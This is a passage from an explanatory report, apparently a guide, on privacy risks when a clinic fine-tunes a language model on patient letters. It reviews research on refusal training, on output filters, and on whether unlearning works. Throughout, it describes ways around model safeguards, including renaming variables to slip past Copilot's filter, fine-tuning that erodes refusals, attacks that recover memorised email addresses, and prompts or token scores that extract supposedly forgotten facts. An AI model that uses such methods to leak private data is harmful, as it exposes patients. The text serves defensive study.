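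The researchers saw the same problem in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with an optional filter for matches of about 150 characters. The filter stopped Copilot from completing a famous piece of code. But when they rewrote the start with French variable names, Copilot supplied the rest in the same style, and the filter didn't block it.

Paraphrase is an even bigger problem for patient letters, because the facts are sensitive however the model words them. If Anna's letter says "Anna Lindqvist, born 3 March 1961, has epilepsy", the filter will catch that sentence but miss "Ms Lindqvist, who is in her sixties, takes medication for seizures". A filter that masks phone numbers would likewise miss one written out in words. The clinic could use another language model to check whether an answer discloses patient information. It would catch more paraphrases, but it would also make mistakes,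 and without access to the records it couldn't distinguish a real patient's diagnosis from an invented one.

An exact-match filter can also leak a little information. If it visibly blocks a sentence for appearing in the training data, the block reveals that the sentence was there. Someone who already has a copy of Anna's letter could use this as a membership test.

Once the clinic has released the weights, a partner hospital with a copy can run the model without the clinic's filters or instructions. Refusal training comes with the weights, but anyone who has them can weaken it with further training.

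### Which users alignment is enough for

Alignment is useful as one layer among several because each layer can stop some of what the others miss. Suppose refusal training lets Anna's number through in five of 10,000 attempts, and a filter catches nine out of ten of those. The number then reaches the user once in 20,000 attempts. If the service allows 100 questions a day, an attacker would need about 200 days on average.

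This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but they may not. For example, a request for Anna's number in French words might get past both the refusal training and a filter that looks for digits. Nasr and colleagues similarly conclude that alignment is promising in general but does not resolve privacy risks in the worst case.

Alignment is probably enough for a doctor who is allowed to read every letter in the training set. If Anna's number turns up in the wrong draft, the clinic must correct an error, but nobody has seen a record they weren't allowed to see. Alignment may also be enough for casual users who see only the model's text output and can ask a limited number of questions, if the data is not very sensitive and the clinic has tested the model with ordinary requests as well as direct questions about patients.

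It is harder to protect psychiatric letters from a receptionist who is not allowed to read them. Refusal training can stop the model from answering direct questions about a patient, but it does not help when the model includes another patient's diagnosis in an ordinary draft, because nothing in the request was suspicious.

Alignment is not enough to protect the clinic against a persistent outsider, a developer who can see token probabilities, or anyone with a copy of the weights. Protection against them depends on what the model learned from the letters.

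## How further training weakens alignment and brings stored data back

A year after launch, the clinic might train its model further on 5,000 new messages about booking appointments, none of which mention Anna Lindqvist. Her phone number may still become easier to obtain, because the new training changes the same weights that store the number and produce the refusals.

The probability that one question brings out her number is a product of two others:

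P(right number) = P(model answers) × P(right number | model answers)

In the earlier example, refusal training reduced the probability that the model gives the right number to 0.0005. Suppose the model answers 1% of such questions, and 5% of those answers contain the right number. If training on the booking messages weakens the refusals so that the model answers 60% of the time, the probability rises to 0.03. If the refusals hold but the model recalls the number four times as often when it does answer, the probability rises to 0.002. If both happen, it rises to 0.12. A clinic that checked only whether the model still refuses would miss the better recall.

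Further training can also make a model worse at judging which private details in its prompt to disclose, even if those details are not stored in its weights. Suppose the prompt contains Anna's full record, and a receptionist asks the model to write a note to Anna's employer confirming an appointment. The model should leave out her epilepsy, but after further training it may mention it.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

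Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can undo refusals. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) recount the evidence in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, citing Xiangyu Qi and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Fine-tuning on ten adversarial examples was enough to break a model's alignment, and even harmless datasets could weaken it.

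Qi's later work on the first few words of an answer suggests why training on harmless data can weaken alignment. If refusals depend mostly on their opening tokens, further training can weaken them by changing only how answers begin. Replies to booking messages rarely start with "I cannot", so nearly every example makes some other opening more probable, such as "Thank you for your message".

In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh tested a case very close to the clinic's. They fine-tuned open chat models of up to 8 billion weights on 5,000 real pairs of booking-support messages, once with the personal data left in and once with it removed. On average, the share of strong refusals to harmful requests from a standard test fell from 42.6% before fine-tuning to less than 10% afterwards.

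The models trained with personal data did worst. At least 10% of their responses were harmful and also leaked personal data. Some of these models even included sensitive identifiers in answers to philosophical questions. Swapping the speakers' roles in the training messages reduced the leaks somewhat but did not reliably restore refusals.

This is a reason for the clinic to remove patients' details from the booking messages before training, but it should not expect that step alone to preserve the refusals. The drop may be a different size in the clinic's model, since the models tested were small and refused fewer than half of the harmful requests to begin with. The test also measured refusals of harmful requests in general, and a model could lose these at a different rate from refusals to disclose patient data.

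The clinic could repeat its refusal training after every round of fine-tuning. That would address the weaker refusals, but it would not show whether the model had become better at recalling Anna's number.

### Email addresses recalled after training on unrelated facts

In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained three chat models further on 1,052 short factual questions, many about obscure subjects, with answers from Wikipedia. None of the questions involved email addresses. The researchers then tested whether the models had become better at recalling Enron employees' email addresses, which the models had memorised in their original training.

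They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to improve reasoning, in which a program checks each answer. The model writes several answers to a question. An answer scores 1 if it contains the correct text, 0.1 if it doesn't, and 0 if it is empty. Training then compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

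If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore mostly strengthens answers the model already sometimes produces. Zhang and Mireshghallah also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

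To test recall, they asked for the addresses of 200 real employees, using five wordings and allowing ten attempts. They had excluded addresses that follow a simple pattern, such as the first and last name separated by a dot. In a second test, they asked the models to list any Enron addresses they knew. The table compares each model before training with the version that recalled the most addresses afterwards:

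| Model | Addresses recalled for 200 names | Refusal rate | Real addresses listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% → 5.0% | 86.3% → 81.2% | 0 → 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% → 13.5% | 12.9% → 7.3% | 5 → 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% → 37.0% | 8.8% → 8.8% | 50 → 83 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled the addresses of 31 people before the training and 74 after, and its refusal rate did not change. The Qwen models refused less often after the training, but this explains little of their increase in recall. Qwen3-8B answered about 1.4 times as many questions as before, while the number of addresses it recalled rose tenfold.

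Zhang and Mireshghallah also checked whether the models were inventing more addresses. They made up 100 employees and their addresses, and training did not lead the model to produce any of these addresses. Before training, 82.0% of the addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 listed were real, compared with 82.2% after training.

These checks don't fully rule out that the model just got better at guessing addresses. The invented addresses combined part of a name with a two-digit number, so they were much harder to guess than a real address based on a nickname. The lists are better evidence of recall because the question named nobody, but a model that knows who worked at Enron could still construct some of those addresses from the company's usual pattern.

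The training questions were also closer to personal data than the paper suggests. One example asks for a named person's birthday. The answer is public, but a question like this still trains the model to recall personal details. Training on chemistry questions, for example, might have had a smaller effect.

The reported gains are also the largest from each training run, and they concern only one company and one kind of detail. Even so, they show that the usual checks before release can miss a large change. Scores on a short general-knowledge test stayed within a narrow range, so a developer who checked only those scores and refusals would have found little wrong.

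Other kinds of training don't always increase recall. In *Decomposed Trust* (2025), fine-tuning Llama 2 models for particular tasks had no consistent effect on how much of their original training data leaked, although the leakage sometimes rose. A clinic therefore can't assume that a new round of training will or won't bring old data back.

### Recovering addresses with and without real examples

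An attacker who can train the model may deliberately try to improve its recall. *The Janus Interface* (2023) describes an attack that fine-tunes a model on a few genuine personal details to recover others. With one example from the Enron emails, the attack recovered 15.5% of the targeted details. Ten examples raised this to 30.6%, but thirty raised it only to 32.1%.

When the attacker's examples contained only Yahoo addresses, nearly 90% of the model's predictions were Yahoo addresses too. Some of the recovered details may therefore have come from the model learning the right format, not from recalling a particular person's address better.

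Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, tested an attack that no longer needed genuine examples and added a control for this kind of guessing. They trained models on 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from Enron, then on Wikipedia text, which made the addresses harder to recall. The attacker had only this later version and no real addresses, and trained an adapter on the guesses to which the model assigned the highest probability.

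This raised the recovery of the target addresses by 6 to 21 percentage points across six models with about 0.1 to 4 billion weights. Recovery remained substantial when the names used for training all belonged to other people and none of the guesses matched a target's address.

It may seem odd that training on wrong answers about other people can help a model recall Anna's address. Li and colleagues explain it with the gradients described earlier. Let g_T be the gradient of the loss on the real addresses and g_S the gradient on the attacker's guesses. After one step with learning rate η,

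new loss on real addresses ≤ old loss − η (g_T · g_S) + ½ s η² ‖g_S‖²

The product g_T · g_S is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and s limits how quickly the slope can change. If the product is large enough to outweigh the last term, the loss on the real addresses falls. For example, with g_T · g_S = 1, η = 0.1, s = 1 and ‖g_S‖² = 2, the loss falls by at least 0.09.

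This can happen even when the guesses are wrong, because answering any name with an email address may rely on some of the same weights. A change that makes a guess about one person more probable can therefore also lower the loss on another person's real address. But a lower loss doesn't guarantee that the model will output the address, so the formula shows how recovery is possible but isn't enough to predict how much data will be recovered.

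In the most informative test, Li and colleagues added the same trained adapters to two matched models, only one of which had learned the target addresses. Recovery rose from 42% to 63% in the model that had learned them and did not rise in the other. If the adapters had only improved guessing, recovery should have risen in the second model too.

Recovery was much weaker when the details had no regular connection with the names. Anna's insurance reference would probably be harder to recover this way than an email address based on her name. Recovery was also much weaker after unlearning, which trains a model to behave as if it had not seen certain data. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text had made the addresses harder to recall but didn't protect them as well as unlearning did, so a clinic shouldn't count on later training to overwrite old letters.

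### Passages from novels, and how much of a book came back

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of passages from other books and generated 100 versions of each passage. They reported that models trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by authors as different as Margaret Atwood and Ta-Nehisi Coates. The longest unbroken passage reproduced in any of the experiments was more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's longest was 26 words.

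Training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels had a similar effect, but training on machine-written stories led to much less copying. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on text like the original training data makes other memorised text easier to extract, and that the summary task alone does not explain the result.

They also report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. In September 2026 Cooper argued that this measure is invalid. It is the share of a book covered by runs of five or more words that also appear in any generated text. The usual minimum run is about 37 words.

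Five matching words can easily be a coincidence, and the prompts make such matches more likely. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "She put the letter back in the drawer", and the summary in the prompt says that she returned a letter to a drawer. A capable model could write the same sentence without having memorised the novel. Liu and colleagues remove matches that copy five or more consecutive words from the summary, but this one would still count because the summary is worded differently.

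Cooper points to 24 combinations of book and model with coverage between 20% and 51%, even though no single output copied more than 20 consecutive words from the passage the model was asked to write. Similarly, after training on machine-written stories, GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, while its longest copied passage stayed at 18 words.

Cooper mainly asks for a test on books published after the models were trained. The models can't have memorised these books, so any coverage would be a false positive. Cooper and colleagues used a similar control when they compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book. They also used this method on *Killer Instinct*, another book from the training data, and found effectively no memorisation, since it scored almost the same as its control.

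The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* does not mention Cooper's critique, but it contains some relevant evidence. The length of the longest match for a passage had almost no correlation with how closely the summary overlapped with that passage, so the summaries probably don't explain the longest matches. They could still explain many of the short ones. Liu and colleagues also compared books with text that the models had generated for unrelated books and found average coverage of 11.1%, well below the main experiments' averages of 35.2% for models trained on the same author and 48.5% for models trained on Murakami and tested on other authors.

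Common phrases therefore explain only part of the coverage. But this comparison can't measure the effect of the summaries, because a summary of an unrelated book doesn't supply the right names and events. The true share of each book that the models can reproduce is still unknown.

The long passages are much stronger evidence because a model can't reconstruct hundreds of consecutive words from a summary, and Cooper accepts them as genuine extraction. Cooper also considers it well established that fine-tuning can reveal data from earlier training. The dispute is about how much of each book was extracted and what that means for copyright.

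The attack also required a copy of the book to write the summaries, and Cooper estimates that generating the text from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500. An attacker who wanted one letter would need far fewer attempts, but would have to know roughly what it said. The clinic's model makes this kind of request easy, because it turns a doctor's notes into letters much as the researchers' models turned summaries into prose. Someone with notes about Anna might recover the wording of her letter and details missing from the notes, although Liu and colleagues tested only books.

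### From public data to a clinic's own letters

The Enron addresses in Zhang and Mireshghallah's study and the novels in Liu and colleagues' study came from the models' original training data. Furukawa and Oprea treat leaks of such data as a separate problem from leaks of an organisation's own fine-tuning data, and they measured only the second. But once the clinic trains the model on something else, the patient letters also become earlier training data.

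It is uncertain how well the findings apply to those letters, because Anna's letter exists in far fewer copies than a famous novel, but the clinic trained the model on it more recently.

The experiment by Li and colleagues is the closest to the clinic's situation. Their models learned the addresses in a controlled stage of training and later trained on unrelated text. Comparison with the matched model shows that the recovered addresses depended on that earlier stage. But the models were small, and the data consisted of short pairs of names and addresses. The result makes it plausible that later training could bring back details from patient letters, but the clinic can't use it to estimate how often that would happen.

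The customer-support study is more direct evidence about an organisation's own data, because the personal details were in the messages used for fine-tuning. It shows that fine-tuning on those messages causes leaks straight away, but it doesn't show whether another round of training would make the same details easier to recall.

The risk also depends on who can train the model further. A partner hospital with a copy of the model can train it on any data it chooses, and so can customers of a fine-tuning service. Zhang and Mireshghallah's result suggests that a service can't prevent this risk just by checking uploaded training data for personal details, because data that passes the check could still improve the model's recall.

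### Judging which details belong in an answer

Many assistants have access to far more information than a task requires. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for an email to a consulate about renewing a visa. The original model writes a suitable email. A model fine-tuned on emotional conversations also mentions the user's inheritance dispute with a sister, which it found in stored notes about the user.

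Goel and colleagues call this a loss of contextual privacy, the ability to judge whether sharing a detail is appropriate in a given situation. They fine-tuned six models, five from OpenAI and one from Meta, and used five datasets across their experiments. Their main test, PrivacyLens, has 493 scenarios in which an assistant with access to personal information must choose what to do. They report the relative change in accuracy, so a fall from 60% to 45% counts as −25%.

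In one experiment, researchers wrote 3,000 office requests, each with two equally useful answers. In one answer, the assistant asks permission before looking through emails or files, while in the other it decides for itself what to look at. Neither answer shares anything inappropriate, yet after training on the second kind, the models' accuracy on PrivacyLens fell by 39% to 98%.

The models trained to ask permission did much better. The paper's text reports losses below 1.5% for them, but its chart shows losses of 14% to 17% for three of the six models. Fine-tuning may therefore do some damage even when the examples show the assistant being careful. The less careful training caused smaller losses on a second test, about details remembered from earlier conversations, and GPT-4o-mini improved by 8%.

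Goel and colleagues found a similar effect with ordinary public datasets. The table shows the change on PrivacyLens after training on each one:

| Model | Emotional conversations | Customer support | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −14.7% | −12.0% | +0.2% |
| GPT-4o | −5.5% | −18.9% | +0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −20.4% | −18.9% | −4.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −24.3% | −17.1% | −1.7% |

The maths problems had little effect, so the content of the training data matters. Adding irrelevant personal details to the emotional conversations increased GPT-4o-mini's loss of accuracy from 24.3% to 33.3%. Even without personal data, training on code that prints its internal variables reduced the accuracy of the two smaller GPT models by about 19% and 20%. Goel and colleagues suspect that the models learn to treat any information they can see as shareable.

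The researchers examined Llama 3 8B on 50 of the scenarios to find out what fine-tuning had changed inside the model. In the original model, a preference for the privacy-protecting option appeared in the last layers, the final stages of its calculation. After fine-tuning, that preference was gone. By the last layer, the internal pattern that distinguished safe from leaky answers had reversed, while the corresponding pattern for common-sense questions had hardly changed. This evidence comes from one small model, but it fits the finding that fine-tuning can weaken privacy protection while general ability remains.

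Models can also keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. On a test of explicitly malicious tasks, scores for the models trained on emotional conversations and customer support fell by no more than about 2%. Choudhari and Singh also used customer-support data but found that refusals collapsed. They tested smaller open models with different requests, so the results don't contradict each other. But good scores on a refusal test are weak evidence of how a model will handle private information in an ordinary task.

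The loss of judgement doesn't appear in every test either. *Decomposed Trust* directly asked Llama 2 models to repeat personal details from earlier in the conversation, and found that fine-tuning for particular tasks sometimes increased leakage and sometimes reduced it. PrivacyLens instead tests whether a model shares personal details while doing another task, which is closer to everyday work at the clinic.

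Of these results, the loss of judgement applies most directly to the clinic, because it doesn't depend on what the model has memorised. It could affect a model that had never trained on a patient letter, if its prompt contained patient records. Training a model to turn notes into complete letters might encourage the problem, since good examples use nearly everything in the notes. The most reliable precaution is to control what goes into the prompt. If the receptionist's software supplies only Anna's name and appointment time, the model can't copy her diagnosis from the prompt into the note to her employer.

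## Training a model to withhold or forget personal data

Keeping Anna Lindqvist's records out of the prompt does not remove details already in the model's weights. If she asks the clinic to delete her data, the clinic can train the model further. Preference training can teach the model to write a placeholder wherever a patient's details would appear, and unlearning lowers the probability of chosen strings, such as Anna's phone number. The clinic could also discard the model and fine-tune a new one without her letters.

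### Preferring the masked text

Refusal training usually works on questions and answers, but a clinic can also aim preference training at the letters themselves. Each example consists of a passage from a letter and two possible continuations: the original text, which is the rejected answer, and a copy with the personal details masked, which is the preferred one. For each example, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(masked) ÷ π_ref(masked)) − log(π(original) ÷ π_ref(original))])

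As before, π is the model in training and π_ref is the model before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When training starts, the bracket is zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the masked text gains probability relative to the original.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. Suppose the model gives the original text a probability of 0.35 and the masked text 0.01. If training raises the masked text's probability to 0.6 and leaves the original's at 0.35, the bracket rises to 4.1 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.51, even though the model is still as likely as before to write Anna's number.

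This kind of training also requires real details in the rejected answers, and preference training can make a model memorise its examples. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) tested what happens to strings that occur only in rejected answers, using 100 invented identifiers and a Gemma model with 2 billion weights. The identifiers' average log probability per token was −7.3 in a model that had never seen them, and between −11.8 and −31.9 in models trained to reject them.

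The rejected answers did not make the identifiers easier to extract. But none of these models had memorised the identifiers beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show that the method removes memorised ones. The very low values could also be a clue. If one phone number is far less probable than similar numbers the model has never seen, someone with access to token probabilities might infer that the clinic trained the model to avoid it.

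### Lowering the probability of chosen strings

Unlearning starts from a set of texts to forget and usually a set of texts to keep. The simplest approach trains normally on the texts to keep and in reverse on the others:

total loss = loss on texts to keep − λ × loss on texts to forget

The number λ sets the strength of the forgetting. Because the loss on a text is the negative logarithm of its probability, it has no upper limit. Even when Anna's number has become practically impossible, training can lower the total further by making it a thousand times less likely again, and these updates can damage weights that the model needs for other text. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) avoids this by using only the rejected half of the DPO loss. Apart from a constant factor, it is

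loss = −log σ(−β × log(π(original) ÷ π_ref(original)))

This loss approaches zero once the text has become much less probable than it was at the start, so the updates fade.

UnDial, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the model a target instead. It subtracts a fixed amount from the model's score for each memorised token and trains the model to match the resulting probabilities. Subtracting 5 divides a token's odds by about 148. If each of the ten tokens in Anna's insurance reference has a probability of 0.9, the target probability for each is about 0.06. The probability of the whole reference would fall from 0.35 to less than one in a trillion.

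Even when a model no longer states a personal detail, an attacker who can see token scores may recover it. If the most probable token is now a word such as "unknown", the correct digit can have a probability of only 0.06 and still be more probable than any other digit. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this weakness. One preference-based method appeared to have made a model forget 82% of the birth years. The researchers then looked only at the scores of tokens relevant to the detail they wanted, and in one task recovered 97% of the supposedly forgotten postcodes.

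### Names that appeared only in the inputs

The hospital study by Szep and colleagues compared several protections on the same data. It used three datasets:

| Dataset | Number of documents | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Invented financial documents in seven languages | About 30,800 | Identify the type of document |
| German pathology reports on bone and soft-tissue tumours | 2,553 | Extract five pieces of information |
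| German discharge summaries | 26,306 | Write a follow-up plan |

The tasks did not require the models to write anyone's name. The researchers masked any personal details in the follow-up plans before training, so those details appeared only in the inputs.

They compared ordinary fine-tuning with four protections. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence training. UnDial and DPO were applied after ordinary fine-tuning, and DPO used masked text as the preferred answer. The fourth, regularisation, applied the UnDial loss to personal details during fine-tuning.

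To test the models, the researchers supplied the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether greedy decoding produced the name. In repeated runs on the discharge summaries with Llama 3.2 1B, this recovered at most three names per run. A stronger test also supplied the name's first letter. The table shows the results over five runs, or three for differential privacy, with medians calculated from the individual runs:

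| Training | Names recovered, mean | Names recovered, median | Different names, mean | Quality of follow-up plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (one test) | 25 | 25 | 15 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.6 | 36 | 14.0 | 0.72 |
| Differential privacy | 27.3 | 30 | 13.0 | 0.70 |
| Unlearning | 29.0 | 31 | 13.8 | 0.70 |
| Preference training | 31.0 | 31 | 13.0 | 0.72 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, differential privacy reduced the mean number of recoveries by 40%, unlearning by 36% and preference training by 32%. Szep and colleagues conclude that even the most effective methods reduce recoveries by only about 40%. But this figure depends heavily on one run, in which ordinary fine-tuning led to 91 recoveries, compared with between 29 and 36 in the other four. The medians differ by only about 15%.

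In a single run on the discharge summaries, regularisation raised the number of names recovered without the first letter from 1 to 2,006, although these included only 17 different names. The researchers attribute the increase to a conflict between the two training objectives. They did not include regularisation in the repeated tests.

### Guesses by the base model

The base model recovered 25 names without having trained on the discharge summaries. It could guess a name from the title and first letter, which leave a limited number of common German surnames, or from the preceding text, which may already contain the name. Some of the fine-tuned models' correct answers must also be guesses of this kind.

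On average, ordinary fine-tuning led to about 21 more recoveries than the base model's 25, while the models with protections had only 2 to 6 more. By this measure, the protections removed 71% to 89% of the leakage that fine-tuning added. With medians instead of means, they removed about half. Subtracting the base model's recoveries assumes that a fine-tuned model still makes the same lucky guesses, and the numbers are too small to show which protection is best.

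Guessing had an even larger effect on postcodes. Without a first letter, the base model produced the right postcode 775 times, using just 19 different codes. After ordinary fine-tuning, it produced the right one 30 times. This drop could be mistaken for evidence that training on patients' records had protected their postcodes.

Szep and colleagues also counted every output that contained any name from the dataset, whether or not it was the right one. Differential privacy did much better on this measure, averaging 327 such outputs, compared with 1,562 for ordinary fine-tuning. But when the researchers presented the same text as a data-recovery task, the base model's count rose from 1,940 to more than 45,000, covering about 17,000 different names. The base model had never seen the summaries, so it couldn't have memorised these names from them and probably copied many from the prompts.

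The other two datasets add less evidence. With greedy decoding, no model produced a correct name from the pathology reports, even when given the first letter. With 32 samples per prompt and no first letter, the ordinary fine-tuned model recovered 63 names, compared with 60 after differential privacy and 56 after unlearning. But the base model, which had never trained on the reports, recovered 72, so these counts are weak evidence of what the protections removed. On the same reports, differential privacy also lowered the information-extraction score from 0.86 to 0.55. On the financial documents, the base model recovered 3,402 names and the ordinary fine-tuned model 3,601. Preference training reduced this to 2,616, but accuracy fell from 87% to 79%. It is unclear whether unlearning helped on these documents, because one table in the paper lists 2,717 recovered names and another lists 4,031.

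The researchers trained UnDial on 6,000 names from the discharge summaries and tested it on other names, so they measured whether unlearning some names also protects the rest. This makes the results less informative about deletion requests. If the clinic put Anna's name on the list of names to unlearn, the effect on her name might be stronger.

The clinic also couldn't protect most patients by unlearning only the most frequent names, because frequency was a poor predictor of extraction in this study. On average, 100 more occurrences in the training data were associated with only about five more extractions.

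### Preference training on a larger model

In a single run with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, preference training removed nearly all the leakage that the tests could detect:

| Training | Names recovered with the first letter | Names recovered in 32 samples per prompt, without it | Quality of follow-up plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 83 | 478 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48 | 226 | 0.74 |
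| Differential privacy | 50 | 264 | 0.72 |
| Unlearning | 51 | 202 | 0.64 |
| Preference training | 3 | 14 | 0.70 |

Forgetting alone cannot explain this result, because a model that had completely forgotten the summaries should still guess some names, as the base model did. Preference training evidently made the model avoid names in general, including ones it could have guessed. The researchers also found that higher learning rates made models mask far too much text.

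A model that avoids names is an improvement for the clinic's ordinary users. But the test doesn't show whether the names are still in the weights, because a model that always writes a placeholder would score zero even if it had memorised every patient's name. The researchers also tried their alternative prompts only on the smaller model.

### Supposedly forgotten facts about invented authors

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested whether people can still get unlearned facts out of a model. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then used six methods to make it forget some of the authors.

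The standard test, forget quality, compares the model's answers to questions about the authors it was meant to forget with those of a model never trained on them. A score near 1 means that the two models behave alike. Two of the methods changed only the model's input, and they scored close to zero when there were 20 authors to forget. The other four methods changed the model's weights and mostly scored well.

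Gupta and colleagues attacked these four models with 40 questions about two authors whose data was meant to be forgotten. They put each question in eight styles, including role play and multiple choice, and had another language model rewrite prompts that failed. A separate model scored how much of the correct answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1. A score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

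| Method | Forget quality | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | Not reported | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representation of the facts | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The attacks succeeded most often, 84.3% of the time, against the method that did worst of the four on the standard test. But they also succeeded about three-quarters of the time against SimNPO, which had an almost perfect score on that test. Elaborate prompts were often unnecessary, since prompts that directly asked for the factual answer succeeded in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases.

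The paper does not report the same attack on a model that had never trained on the two authors, so these rates are hard to interpret. In one successful attack, the model gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which it could have inferred from the surname. The judge also made mistakes. It counted an answer as a leak when the model gave the jobs of an author's parents as architect and journalist, although the correct answer was florist and game developer. In a check of ten responses, a person agreed with the judge on seven. Of the three errors, two were answers wrongly counted as leaks and one was a leak that the judge missed.

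However, guessing cannot explain all the recoveries. After unlearning with NPO, the model exactly reproduced a 27-word sentence from the reference answer about how an author's parents had influenced his writing. Unlearning therefore left some facts recoverable, but the true share could be well below 84.3%.

Translation was much less effective. When Gupta and colleagues asked the questions in seven other languages without the adversarial prompts, only 2.95% of responses counted as leaks, though this figure isn't directly comparable because they measured it by word overlap. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that forgetting often carries over between closely related languages but can be much weaker across more distant languages and scripts. A clinic whose patients speak several languages should test in each of them.

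Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that information can look forgotten without being hard to recover. The clinic therefore can't verify that the model has forgotten Anna's number just by having staff ask for it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, found no standard evaluation that reliably shows whether information is hard to recover or only looks forgotten.

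### Checking unlearning against a retrained model

Membership inference is another way to check whether unlearning worked. If it did, Anna's letter should look no more like training data than comparable letters the model has never seen, so the AUC should be near 0.5. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) shows that this check can give the wrong result even when the deletion is complete.

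Researchers trained adapters for two small language models on 1,000 texts, then trained new adapters from the same base models without 200 of those texts. The new adapters could not have learned anything from those 200, so a valid test should have given an AUC near 0.5. In one case the AUC was 0.257 because the comparison texts came from a different population. It rose to 0.523 when the researchers used comparison texts from the same source as the 200.

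An AUC near 0.5 can also mislead, because unlearning that badly damages a model can erase the difference between training texts and others. Gulati and Wunder therefore also measured how far unlearning moved the loss towards the retrained model's:

shift = (loss after unlearning − loss before) ÷ (loss after retraining − loss before)

If the loss on Anna's letter was 1.2 after fine-tuning and would be 1.8 after retraining without it, unlearning that raises the loss to 1.5 covers half the difference, which is a shift of 0.5. To pass, a method needed a shift of at least 0.5 on the deleted texts and, on the same scale, no more than 0.2 in either direction on the remaining ones. The AUC had to be between 0.45 and 0.55, and perplexity could rise by no more than 10%. In the setting where retraining had confirmed that the membership test was valid, no tested version of three unlearning methods met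 all the conditions.

Unlearning can even draw attention to the person who asked for it. Gulati and Wunder point out that someone who has the model from both before and after unlearning may be able to identify the deleted records from the changes in their loss. A partner hospital that receives both versions could test a letter about Anna and learn that the clinic had removed it. The same comparison could work if the clinic retrained the model without her letter, since the loss on it would rise then too.

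### Retraining without the record

To retrain, the clinic goes back to the base model and repeats the fine-tuning without Anna's letters. It cannot continue from the current adapter, which may already contain her details. Unlike unlearning, retraining does not depend on finding every prompt that might reveal her number, because the new adapter is never trained on her letters.

This certainty covers only the data the clinic leaves out. Anna's details may also appear in a relative's letter, in correspondence quoted by another doctor, or in training examples that the old model generated, so the clinic needs an index of which training documents mention which patients. If the base model learned something about her from the web, retraining the adapter won't remove that either.

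Retraining a small fine-tune is often affordable. Szep and colleagues trained on about 21,000 discharge summaries, roughly as many documents as the clinic has letters, and each run took at most 24 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor. If an A100 costs $2 an hour to rent, a run costs less than $50. The clinic would also have to repeat its refusal training and tests, which could cost more than the computing. Gulati and Wunder note that an organisation that can afford retraining can simply deploy the retrained model.

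Retraining is much harder if the clinic fine-tunes all the weights of a very large model, receives deletion requests every day, or no longer has the remaining letters. The clinic could collect requests and retrain once a month, suspending or restricting access to the model in the meantime. It could also divide the letters into ten groups, with all of Anna's in the same group, train a separate adapter on each group, and retrain only the adapter that used hers. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) describes methods of this kind but warns that they can require a lot of storage and memory, and that models built from separate adapters may perform less well on new data.

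Two training runs on the same letters can produce different weights, because the order of the documents and other random choices vary. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a way to replay a run exactly. In a test where nothing was deleted, it reproduced all 162 million weights of a small Pythia model. The method works only if the developer recorded the necessary details during the original run. The clinic doesn't need an exact replay to remove Anna's letters, but it should keep the base model, the training settings and the list of documents so that it can repeat the training.

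Retraining also protects better if someone later trains the model on the deleted text again. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that models unlearned with common methods quickly recovered the text. None of these methods changes copies the clinic has already shared. If a partner hospital still has last year's model, Anna's number may still be in it, and the clinic has to ask the hospital to delete that copy.

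## Data minimisation: removing details and keeping documents out of training

Data minimisation means using only the personal data that a task needs, which European data protection law also requires. It protects privacy because a model cannot memorise a phone number that was never in its training data. The clinic has a series of choices to make, and the early ones protect the most. Choosing not to fine-tune keeps every letter out of the model's weights, whereas using a tool to mask names still leaves any names it misses in the training data.

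### Whether to fine-tune at all

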